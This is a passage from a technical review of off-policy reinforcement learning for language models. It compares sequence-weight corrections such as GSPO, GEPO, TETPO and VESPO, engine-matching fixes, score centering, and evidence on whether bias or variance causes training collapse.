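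The same limit on s also allows different sequence weights at different lengths. An s of 1.0004 corresponds to a sequence weight of 1.5 at 1,000 tokens, 55 at 10,000 and about 160,000 at 30,000. Cai and colleagues add that an acceptable average can hide large shifts within a response. If every token in the first half of a 10,000-token response has become 0.1% more likely and every token in the second half 0.1% less likely, s is almost exactly 1, even though the learner is about 150 times as likely as the sampler to produce the first half.

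Developers also have to choose a clipping range that suits the ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a range designed for token ratios has no effect in GSPO. In the running example, a range of 0.8 to 1.2 would almost never exclude a response. But if a developer forgets to take the root, clipping affects nearly every response.

### Self-normalisation within a prompt group

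Another option is to self-normalise the exact sequence weights within a group of G responses to the same prompt. The estimate is then a weighted average of the group's rewards, so it stays within their range.

The cost is a bias of order 1/G. For a quantity f with true average μ, a standard approximation is

$$\text{bias}\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[w^2(f-\mu)\big]$$

In the earlier example with a refusal and a harmful answer, the target's harm rate is 40%, and the formula gives a bias of −10 percentage points for groups of eight. An exact calculation gives an average estimate of 30.6%, so the actual bias is −9.4 points. Much of this bias comes from the 43% of groups that contain no harmful answer, where the estimate is zero. Adding prompts with eight responses each reduces the variance but not the bias, because every group's estimate is biased in the same way.

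The approximation assumes that G is large enough for the weights to average out, which fails for long responses. Suppose the log-weights of eight responses lie at their expected positions when ranked from lowest to highest. The running example then gives the following results:

| Response length (tokens) | Heaviest response's share of the weight | ESS out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 6.2 |
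| 10,000 | 62% | 2.3 |
| 30,000 | 84% | 1.4 |

At 30,000 tokens, the estimate is close to the reward of the response with the largest weight, and the update is mostly that response's gradient. That response may not be typical of the target. In about 71% of groups of eight at this length, every response is less likely under the target than under the sampler. The largest weight is typically about 0.34, but self-normalisation, which sets the average weight to 1, raises it to 6.7 and hides how badly the group represents the target.

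Group Expectation Policy Optimization (GEPO) replaces the denominator of each weight. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEPO*, designed it for training across distant data centres, where samplers can lag far behind the learner. It divides each response's probability under the learner by a single number for the whole group:

$$w_i^{\text{GEPO}}=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j q_j^2\big/\sum_j q_j}$$

Here p_i and q_i are the geometric means of the token probabilities under the learner and the sampler. A response can't get an enormous weight just because its own sampler probability was tiny. However, the weights are unequal even when the two models are identical. If two responses have geometric means of 0.9 and 0.7 under both models, the exact weights are both 1, but GEPO gives 1.11 and 0.86. GEPO therefore favours responses that the model already finds likely.

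Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the bias but consider it mild. For advantages no larger than 1, they bound it by a ratio they estimate at about 1, which allows an error as large as the largest advantage. The experiments are better evidence for the method. With Qwen3-8B and delays of up to 64 updates, GEPO's average score on four mathematics benchmarks peaked at 62.6% and ended at 60.8%. GSPO's score fell from a peak of 58.4% to 46.4%, and GRPO's from 56.6% to 55.8%.

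### TETPO and a target effective sample size

Taking a root need not remove nearly all of the correction. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, raise each sequence weight to a power α between 0 and 1 and then self-normalise within the prompt group. An α of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and an α of 0 makes them all equal. For each group, TETPO chooses

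$$\alpha^*=\max\left\{\alpha\in[0,1]:\ \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i^{\alpha}\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^{2\alpha}}\ge\kappa G\right\}$$

where κ is the required ESS as a share of the group. The experiments used κ = 0.85 and groups of eight, so the ESS had to be at least 6.8. The ESS never rises as α increases, so a simple search finds α by repeatedly halving the interval, at almost no extra cost.

The tempered weights are exact importance weights for a different distribution:

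$$p_\alpha(y|x)=\frac{p(y|x)^{\alpha}\,q(y|x)^{1-\alpha}}{Z_\alpha(x)},\qquad Z_\alpha(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(x,y)^\alpha\big]$$

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues call this a geometric bridge because it moves from the sampler to the target as α goes from 0 to 1. In the example with the refusal and the harmful answer, the distribution at α = 0.5 produces the harmful answer 21% of the time, compared with 10% for the sampler and 40% for the target. The constant Z_α depends on the prompt, so it cancels within a group but not between groups.

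For log-normal weights, the bridge's average log-weight lies a fraction α of the way from the sampler's to the target's. In the same typical groups of eight as before, the target ESS gives an α of about 0.77 at 1,000 tokens, 0.24 at 10,000 and 0.14 at 30,000. TETPO keeps far more of the correction than GSPO, whose exponent at 10,000 tokens is 0.0001, but for long responses its bridge is still much closer to the sampler than to the learner.

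TETPO guarantees that the variance of the normalised weights within a group is at most 1/κ − 1, or about 0.18, however stale the data are. As a result, the squared size of a group's weighted gradient is at most 1/κ times the average squared size of the individual gradients. This limits the damage one group can do, but not how much the estimate would vary between samples.

A further theorem limits the difference in average reward between the bridge and the target, for a fixed α and rewards no larger than R_max in size:

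$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]\big|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sqrt{\chi^2(p_\alpha\,\|\,p)}$$

With rewards of 0 or 1 and the values of α above, the limit is about 0.15 at 1,000 tokens and 3.0 at 10,000. The second limit is useless because the difference cannot exceed 1. The theorem also does not cover the bias from small groups or from choosing α after seeing the weights. It does not apply exactly to the experiments, because the recorded probabilities did not include the effect of top-k and top-p sampling. The bounds on the weights still hold, because they apply to any positive numbers.

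Tempering also guarantees that no response gets a weight of zero. But TETPO then applies PPO clipping, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2. In a typical group that just meets the target ESS, the eight normalised weights run from about 0.46 to 1.83, and five of them fall outside the clipping range. If the two responses with the largest weights are successes, clipping removes them from the update. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a response can have a positive weight and still contribute no gradient.

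The experiments compared five methods on training data between 1 and 32 updates old, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs per method.

| Method | Qwen3-Base-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

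TETPO beats the next best method by 2.1 points on the first model and 2.3 on the second, with standard deviations between runs of at most 0.9 points. The result is encouraging, but there are two reasons to doubt the baselines. The paper lists only one clipping range, 0.8 to 1.2, and if GSPO used it too, its filter had almost no effect. The paper also describes GEPO's denominator as an average of the learner's probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues define it with the sampler's.

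GEPO's reward dropped sharply during these runs, even though it had been stable in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with longer delays. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues penalised divergence from the old policy, with a coefficient of 0.005, and Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues did not. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the coefficient to 0.001 on a smaller model, GEPO's final score fell from 43.5% to 25.1%, so GEPO's weights alone are evidently not enough to keep training stable.

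### VESPO and a smooth weight function

*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues against dividing by length at all. Suppose two responses, of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, both have an average log-ratio of 0.001 per token. Their true weights are about 2.7 and 22,000, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001. The paper also shows that the distribution GSPO implicitly targets approaches the sampler's own distribution as responses grow longer. *ReSPO* (2026) makes the same criticism and, like VESPO, applies one fixed function to the sequence weight at every length.

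Shen and colleagues derive their function by asking which distribution h would be best to target, given the available samples. They choose h to minimise

$$\text{KL}(h\,\|\,q)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{h}[\log w]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{h}[w]\le C$$

The first term keeps h near the sampler, so that the samples are informative about it. The second favours responses that are more likely under the learner than under the sampler. The constraint is there to control variance, because the average of w under h equals the mean squared weight when h is the target. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

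$$h(y|x)\;\propto\;q(y|x)\,w^{\alpha}\,e^{-\lambda w}$$

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Without the exponential factor, this is TETPO's bridge. With it, the weight rises at first and then falls towards zero. The version used in training is

$$\phi(w)=w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)}$$

which is 1 when w is 1. Responses with positive advantages use c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3, and those with negative advantages use 3 and 2. For a success, a sequence weight of 0.5 becomes 1.12, a weight of 2 becomes 0.20, and a weight of 8 becomes about 0.00000005. The function never exceeds 1.21 for successes or 1.24 for failures.

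The derivation justifies the shape of the function but not these constants, which Shen and colleagues chose because they worked well. Near w = 1, the function for failures grows in proportion to w, as in exact importance sampling. The function for successes shrinks in proportion to 1/w, the opposite of the exact correction. This reduces the influence of successes that the learner has already made more likely, much as PPO clipping does, but without a sudden cutoff.

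VESPO also suppresses responses with low sequence weights, which are the majority when responses are long. In the running example, VESPO gives a successful response a weight of at least 0.1 only if its sequence weight is between about 0.08 and 2.3. That range contains 53% of responses at 10,000 tokens and 13% at 30,000. VESPO is therefore a gradual filter that favours responses with similar probabilities under both models.

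Shen and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with between 4 and 64 updates per batch, allowing sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. These are the average scores on four benchmarks for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
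| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 61.8% |

The scores come from each method's best checkpoint, but VESPO's training curves were also stable at every setting, while GSPO's reward collapsed around step 1,200 with four updates per batch. VESPO's advantage was smaller on other models. With eight updates per batch, it tied with SAPO, which applies a smooth function to token ratios, at 60.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base, and beat GRPO by 28.3% to 26.8% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With the same constants, it averaged 63.0% on three programming benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for SAPO and 60.9% for GRPO.

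Shen and colleagues also applied VESPO's function to length-normalised weights. Training collapsed at around step 350 when they divided the log-weight by T, and the gradients spiked periodically when they divided it by √T. They attribute this to a bias towards longer responses. But length normalisation also brings every weight close to 1, where VESPO's function is close to 1 too, so the function no longer suppresses anything. The experiment may therefore mainly show that training on stale data needs some filter.

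### Which policy the estimate describes

All of these methods gain stability by changing the distribution that the weights represent. Suppose the refusal and the harmful answer in the earlier example each have 100 tokens, and the two models differ only in how often they choose each answer. The true rate of harm is 40%. GSPO's weights, before clipping, are 1.014 for the harmful answer and 0.996 for the refusal. With unlimited data and self-normalisation, these weights would give an estimate of 10.2%, almost exactly the sampler's rate. Tempering with an α of 0.5 would give 21%.

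VESPO can even move the estimate away from the target. Its function for failures reduces the harmful answer's sequence weight from 4 to 0.16. The estimated rate of harm would then be 3%, below the rate for either model. With the function for successes, it would be about 0.02%. Shen and colleagues intended these functions for training, not for measuring rates, but the example shows how little weight they give to behaviour that has recently become common.

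Larger groups do not remove this error. Ordinary self-normalisation approaches the target's true average as G grows, but TETPO requires the ESS to be a fixed share of the group. At 10,000 tokens in the running example, α would settle at about 0.20 however large the group. If TETPO instead required a fixed number of effective samples, α would rise as groups grew, and the estimate would gradually approach the target's true average.

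As with truncation, the bias matters less in training if the update still points in a useful direction. For a fixed α, the gradient of the bridge's average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[R]=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}\Big[\big(R-\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[R]\big)\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\Big]$$

Apart from the factor α, this is the update that tempered weights would give without clipping if the baseline were the bridge's own average reward. That update improves the bridge, which lies between the sampler and the learner, and will often improve the learner too. TETPO follows this direction only roughly because it uses the unweighted group average as its baseline and clips the result. The same argument does not justify using these weights to estimate the learner's average reward. They give an estimate of the bridge's average reward, which would remain wrong for the learner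 with any amount of data.

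## The case for removing the mismatch instead of reweighting

If the sampler and the target give every token the same probability, every weight is 1 and there is nothing to cap, shrink or normalise. Some researchers try to close the gap between the two models. Software changes can make the engine factor in each token ratio exactly 1, and copying the learner's parameters to the sampler more often brings the staleness factor closer to 1. For the gap that remains, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) subtracts a correction from the gradient instead of multiplying the gradient by a ratio.

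### Making the engines agree

Some fixes add almost no overhead. Li and colleagues, who split each log-ratio into an engine part and a staleness part, recommend that the sampler report the distribution it actually drew from, for example after any top-p cut. It should also pass token IDs to the learner, because retokenizing the text can produce a different sequence. Batch selection should not depend on how responses turned out, because filtering them by reward or postponing long ones means the training sample no longer follows q.

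Rounding is harder to fix. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of the variation in inference software to batch size. A kernel (a program that runs on a graphics processor) usually computes each sum within one processor core. When a batch is too small to occupy every core, the kernel splits each sum across several cores and combines the parts, which changes the rounding. A token's probability can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, but they leave cores idle when batches are small.

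These kernels alone do not make two engines agree. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other causes of mismatch, including the number of processors sharing a calculation, different routines for the same function, and the type of processor. *IsoExec*, a description of one system for matching engines, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) address the number of processors by fixing the order in which they combine their partial sums.

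Training and inference engines can be made to agree exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run with Qwen3-1.7B in which every operation matched between vLLM and the training library TorchTitan, so the KL divergence between the engines was exactly zero. The model earned a higher reward over 100 steps than it did with unmatched engines, but the run was 2.4 times slower. Part of the slowdown came from running both programs without compilation, which combines many small operations into larger ones. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compilation and related changes later made generation 48 times faster and training 9 times faster. Both speedups are relative to the uncompiled version, so they don't show how much exact agreement slows a run.

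Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, measured how much removing the mismatch slowed a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each training step took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, or 25% longer. Generation was 31% slower and training was 19% slower. The training and inference engines were difficult to match for this model because some of its layers compress earlier text into a running state. Training software updates that state in chunks and inference software updates it one token at a time, so the rounding differs. An earlier solution used the token-by-token method in both engines, which made work two to three times slower on mathematics and about five times slower on an agent task.

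Using a more precise number format is a simpler way to reduce the mismatch. Most developers use BF16, in which the numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. In FP16 they are 1/1,024 apart, although FP16 covers a narrower range of magnitudes. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that using FP16 in both engines substantially reduces the mismatch. Some mismatch remains because the order of addition still affects the result. Avoiding 8-bit arithmetic in the sampler also helps. Li and colleagues found that log-probabilities differed by about 0.02 per token with an 8-bit sampler and by less than 0.001 with a 16-bit one. However, 8-bit generation is attractive because it is fast.

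The best evidence that exact agreement is worth having comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, which compared vLLM with VeXact, an exactly matched engine. A 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but kept rising with VeXact and reached 0.753. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward from matching, but that run had only 50 steps, too few to rule out a collapse like the one after step 280.

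Reweighting also cannot remove the difference between the model being trained and the model people use, because even an exact weight gives the gradient for the model as the training software computes it, while users get the model as the inference software computes it. In the first ten steps of one run with unmatched engines, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. However, capping token ratios and dropping badly mismatched responses produced results close to VeXact's, so developers may not always need exact agreement.

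### Replaying expert choices

Mixture-of-experts models need a further fix, because the two engines can choose different experts for the same token. When routing replay makes the training software reuse the inference software's choice, e, the token ratio becomes

$$r_t^{\text{replay}}=\frac{p_\theta(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t},e)}{q_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t},e)}$$

With replay, both probabilities are computed with the same experts, so a change of expert cannot make the ratio jump. But the numerator is no longer the learner's own probability, because the learner might have routed the tokens to other experts. Zheng and colleagues point out that replay therefore changes the target policy. The update improves a model with fixed experts, but the developer deploys one that routes freely, and more data will not remove the resulting bias.

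Replaying the inference software's choices biases every update by altering its target, while replaying the training software's earlier choices does so only from the second update on a batch, because the parameters have not changed before the first. This may be why the latter worked better in the Qwen experiments with two updates per batch, though training with it collapsed at four or more.

### Keeping the sampler up to date

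Even when the sampler and learner run on perfectly matched engines, their probabilities diverge once the learner's parameters are updated. Copying those parameters to the sampler more often reduces the divergence. Li and colleagues trained against a fixed sampler and found that, for the first 20 steps, the average log-ratio grew roughly with the square of the distance the parameters had moved. If updates keep moving the parameters in the same direction, halving the interval between copies therefore cuts the largest divergence to about a quarter.

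In the running example, a 30,000-token response has a log-variance of 12, and the ESS is 0.0006% of the sample. If staleness caused all of that variance, halving the interval would reduce the log-variance to 3 and raise the ESS to about 5%. Halving it again would raise the ESS to 47%. Capping or shrinking the weights can't raise the ESS this much without moving the estimate away from the target.

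Li and colleagues copy the parameters whenever the ESS of the staleness ratios, computed over individual tokens, falls below half. This limit is loose, since ten independent tokens at that level would have a sequence-level ESS of about 0.1%. It still prevented collapse in three runs of Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles. Each run needed one copy in 40 steps, and average accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training.

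Without the copies, two of three runs ended below the untrained model's 33.4%, even though the method still clipped ratios and centered gradients. Measurements on the sampler's text showed no problem, but in the learner's own responses, about 90% of the divergence came from tokens that the old model gave a probability below 0.1%. The sampler almost never produced these tokens, so neither weighting nor centering could act on them.

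Frequent copying wastes time if generation has to stop and wait for training. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, run generation and training at the same time but limit staleness. Finished responses go into a queue, and the samplers stop starting new batches when it fills up, so responses do not wait through many updates. The samplers also receive new parameters at regular intervals. The system had up to 3.22 times the throughput of MindSpeed-RL, the framework they built it on, with no visible loss in convergence.

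Long agent episodes are a more serious obstacle. Marek and Ryabinin note that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others last hours or days. At 1,534 seconds per step, as in Jiang's run, a one-day episode would span 56 steps. The learner can wait for the episode to finish, or the sampler can switch to newer parameters partway through, but then the beginning was still generated with old parameters. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) adds that exact agreement between engines is inefficient and hard to maintain when developers quantise the sampler, change engines or update kernels often. The falling overhead of exact agreement weakens this objection to removing engine mismatch, but some staleness is unavoidable in asynchronous training.

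### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin's correction for the remaining gap starts from a single prefix. Let p_v and q_v be the probabilities that the learner and the sampler give to token v, and let s_v = ∇_θ log p_v, which statisticians call the score. The learner's average score is zero because its probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_v p_v s_v=\sum_v \nabla_\theta p_v=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The sampler's average score, s̄ = Σ_v q_v s_v, is generally not zero. Let R be the reward or advantage of the response. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the uncorrected update at this prefix is

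$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\text{Cov}_q(R,s)+\bar R\,\bar s$$

Here R̄ is the sampler's average reward after this prefix. Only the covariance depends on which tokens lead to which rewards. Marek and Ryabinin call the other term, R̄s̄, the drift. It depends on the rewards only through their average. Since s̄ is minus the gradient of KL(q‖p), the drift moves the learner towards the sampler when the average reward is positive and away from it when the average is negative. On-policy, s̄ is zero, so the drift is also zero.

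In the earlier example, the sampler gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the learner gives it 40% of the time. If each answer is one token and the learner's only parameter is the log-odds of the harmful answer, the scores are 0.6 for the harmful answer and −0.4 for the refusal. When both answers earn a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, but the average update is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.3, which moves the learner towards the sampler.

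Score centering subtracts the sampler's average score from each token's score:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,(s-\bar s)]=\text{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

The centred scores in the example, 0.9 and −0.1, average to zero under the sampler, so equal rewards no longer change the learner.

The sampler is a distorted copy of the learner, and each new copy carries over the errors of the last round and adds the distortion again, so the learner keeps drifting. If the sampler were fixed, the drift would stop once the learner matched it. Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by adding noise to the sampler's parameters. When they kept refreshing the sampler, training was least stable with rewards of 1 or 0, which make the average reward positive everywhere. When they trained on a fixed sampler's responses, training was stable only with those rewards.

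An importance weight also removes the drift, but it does so by multiplying by a ratio that depends on which token the sampler drew. Capping that ratio brings back part of the drift. The centering term does not depend on the token drawn, so it adds no random multiplier, and there is no product of ratios over the response to degenerate.

Group-centred rewards do not remove the drift, because GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt, while drift depends on the average at each prefix. Suppose rewards are 1 or −1 and the model solves a problem half the time, so the prompt's average is 0. After a good first step the model might succeed 90% of the time, for an average of 0.8, and after a bad one 10% of the time, for an average of −0.8. Drift then pulls the learner towards the sampler on every token after the good step and away from it on every token after the bad one, including tokens that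 don't affect the answer. A perfect value model would remove the drift by subtracting the right average at each prefix, but score centering removes it without needing such a model.

Computing s̄ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a Qwen3 model, a batch of 1,024 responses with 32,000 tokens each would need about 20 terabytes of storage. Marek and Ryabinin keep only the 128 most likely tokens, a set H, and assume that the sampler divides the remaining probability in the same proportions as the learner. If ρ is the sampler's remaining probability divided by the learner's, then

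$$\bar s\;\approx\;\sum_{v\in H}q_v s_v+\rho\sum_{v\notin H}p_v s_v=\sum_{v\in H}(q_v-\rho\,p_v)\,s_v$$

The last step holds because the learner's average score is zero, so the sum outside H is the negative of the sum inside it. Storage fell to roughly 34 gigabytes, and the runs took at most 1% longer. Even 32 tokens worked as well as the full vocabulary in experiments with sequences of up to 1,024 tokens.

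### What centering leaves uncorrected

The covariance is still an average over the sampler's tokens. In the example, if only the harmful answer earns a reward of 1, the on-policy update is 0.24 and the centred update is 0.09. With two options, the centred update always points in the right direction, but with more it may not. It is smallest for options the sampler rarely takes. If the sampler takes a line of reasoning 1% of the time and the learner takes it 10% of the time, the centred update is about a ninth of the correct size.

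Centering does not correct the errors that arise because the sampler also generated the prefix and the rest of the response. Li and colleagues derive the exact bias, which consists of these errors, the error in the covariance and any error from the top-k approximation. The size of the bias need not match how extreme the sequence weight is. With their 8-bit sampler, the engine differences in long responses added up to 8.9 in log-probability, a sequence weight of about 1/7,300, yet the bias of the centered gradient was no larger than the noise. With a stale sampler, the bias grew as the learner moved. Marek and Ryabinin therefore recommend combining centering with capped or masked token ratios when the learner can move far between copies.

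Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, add a penalty that keeps the learner near the sampler. Their average update at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[R\,\big(u\,s-\mathbb{E}_q[u\,s]\big)\Big]-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where u is either 1 or the capped token ratio, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Centering removes a pull whose strength and direction depend on the average reward, and the penalty replaces it with a steady pull towards the sampler.

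They also replace the top-k approximation with extra tokens drawn from the sampler's distribution at each position, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average score. This method scored higher than the top-128 method in every test, contrary to what Marek and Ryabinin's results suggest. The mathematics tests had only one run per setting. However, they allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and small errors in the top-k approximation may matter more over longer text.

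The table shows the final scores of four versions of centering. The first four tasks are online shopping, using apps, following instructions in a simple simulated world, and a survival game called Crafter. These tasks have three runs each, with a new copy of the learner every 64 updates. The last two rows cover fixing software bugs with fully asynchronous training at two learning rates, with one run each. Crafter has its own scoring scale, and the other scores are percentages.

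| Task | Centering | Centering, capped ratios | Centering, penalty | Centering, penalty, capped ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 41.4 | 52.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| AppWorld | 12.3 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Crafter | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, lower rate | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 54.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, higher rate | 21.1 | 36.0 | 47.9 | 54.5 |

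The penalty helped most where the models differed more. On SWE-bench Verified, the average gap in log-probability for centering with capped ratios was about twice as large at the higher learning rate as at the lower one. The penalty improved the score by 18 points at the higher rate but reduced it by 4 points at the lower rate. On WebShop, ordinary token ratios with PPO clipping did as well as the best version of centering.

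Bai and colleagues' proof requires token ratios to stay within a range that shrinks in proportion to response length, unless the penalty is added, in which case the range can stay fixed. But the theorem uses β = 2, while the experiments on the first four tasks used 0.01, a penalty 200 times weaker. The results also only partly support doing without ratios, since the best version in five of the six rows still multiplies each token's gradient by a capped ratio.

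## Is it variance or bias that makes off-policy training collapse?

Off-policy training runs often improve for a while and then fail within a few updates, and researchers disagree about why. Huang and colleagues blame variance. In their view, a few responses with enormous weights come to dominate the updates, which push the model in more or less random directions. Marek and Ryabinin blame bias, a small error in a consistent direction that compounds with each update.

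Bias accumulates faster than random error. If the random errors are independent, their sum grows with √k after k updates, while the sum of a constant bias grows with k. A bias a tenth as large as the noise would be almost impossible to detect in a single batch, but after 100 updates both would have moved the model equally far. A larger batch reduces variance without changing the bias, whereas capping the weights reduces variance by adding bias.

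### Collapse with truncated sequence weights

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, with a sampler up to ten updates behind the learner. Each batch had 512 responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and they truncated the sequence weights at 8. The ESS declined gradually and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampler and the learner then shot up, after which training reward and test accuracy fell sharply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed in the same way on grade-school math.

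The ESS falling first is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ESS and the KL divergence both measure the gap between the two models, and the ESS is far more sensitive over long responses. Suppose the KL divergence averages 0.001 per token, which would look like zero on a chart that also shows the later spike. Over 2,000 tokens it adds up to 2, and by the log-normal approximation the ESS is then below 2% of the batch. The ESS would therefore fall first regardless of what made the models diverge.

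The cap limits the weights used in the update but not those used to compute the ESS. In the same example, computing the ESS from weights truncated at 8 raises it to about 17% of the batch, or 87 of the 512 responses, but the truncation discards about 32% of the total weight. The update therefore depends on far more than a handful of responses, but it has a large bias.

Interventions are better evidence of the cause than the order of events. VCPO, which lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses a baseline to minimise variance, prevented the collapse. On MATH, it scored 71.6% after 93 GPU hours, compared with 72.0% after 134 GPU hours for synchronous training. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, it scored 41.9% after 90 GPU hours, compared with 38.4% after 143 for synchronous training. Training remained stable even when the samplers were up to 128 updates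 behind the model being trained.

In the tool-use task, training with truncation alone collapsed after a brief spike in the size of the gradient. VCPO remained stable and reached the accuracy of synchronous training 2.5 times faster, because each update was about 1.8 times faster and it needed 220 updates instead of 300.

Huang and colleagues also tested the two controls separately, and each improved stability and accuracy over truncation alone. But both controls also affect bias. A lower learning rate reduces bias by keeping the learner closer to the sampler. Truncation with a fixed learning rate ten times lower was also more stable, but it learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. The baseline changes the average update slightly because VCPO caps the weights.

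*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes a method that targets gradient variance more directly by choosing a separate baseline for each token. In training on single-turn reasoning, this kept the KL divergence between the training and sampling models small and delayed collapse. Lower variance would be the only explanation if the data had been exactly on-policy, because the baseline could not then have changed the average update. But when the two models differ, a baseline that depends on the prefix can also cancel part of the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe. Huang and colleagues found that training with this method still eventually collapsed on MATH when the samplers were ten updates behind.

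### Collapse without large weights

Marek and Ryabinin compared correction methods using the same objective, the same optimiser and one update per batch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown three times with each method. To control the amount of mismatch, they added fixed random noise to the sampler's parameters. At three increasing noise levels, DPPO collapsed at roughly steps 160, 80 and 20. Training with capped token ratios was stable at the lowest level and collapsed at roughly steps 180 and 40 at the other two. At the highest level, only methods that used score centering trained stably.

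They then replaced the artificial noise with more realistic mismatch. With an 8-bit sampler, score centering did best, with or without token ratios, and PPO collapsed. With a sampler that received new parameters only every 64 updates, PPO remained stable, and centering did best when combined with capped or masked token ratios.

In a larger experiment, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with three levels of sampler precision. With 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, even the uncorrected policy gradient reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also reduced the sampler's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier text, to 4-bit precision, the uncorrected gradient collapsed within 200 steps, while centering reached 52% and capped token ratios reached 51%. With a cruder integer format for both the arithmetic and the cache, centering reached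 30%, capped ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

Training with the uncorrected gradient collapses even though every response has a weight of 1, so none can dominate through its weight. This is a serious problem for any general explanation based on weight degeneracy. Centering is a cleaner intervention than VCPO's controls because it can remove drift without reducing the randomness of the sample much. For engine mismatch, this is good causal evidence that bias makes training collapse.

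These experiments used deliberately severe mismatch and short responses, limited to 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one. Marek and Ryabinin treat this as a stand-in for long runs with milder mismatch. They suggest that errors that accumulate slowly could explain why *FP8-RL* found 8-bit sampling stable with token-level weights, while Microsoft researchers saw runs diverge even with 16-bit sampling. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot confirm it because their runs were short and their errors large.

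### Staleness multiplied by learning rate

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied staleness without sequence weights. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using ordinary GRPO with clipped token ratios and no further correction for staleness. They varied the learning rate and how many updates the learner made before they copied its parameters to the sampler again. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

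| Learning rate | Copy every 8 updates | Copy every 16 updates | Copy every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Every run was stable when the copying interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when that product was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues explain this with a bound on the bias. Between copies, the learner can move at most SηU, where S is the copying interval, η is the learning rate and U is the largest size of an update before multiplying by η. If the bias is at most proportional to the distance moved since the last copy, its bound resets to zero with every copy and never exceeds a constant times Sη.

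If variance causes the collapse, the boundary should be about the same. For small changes, the variance of the log-weights grows with the square of the distance between the models, so the ESS of a given set of responses would also depend mainly on Sη. We therefore can't distinguish the two explanations from the boundary alone.

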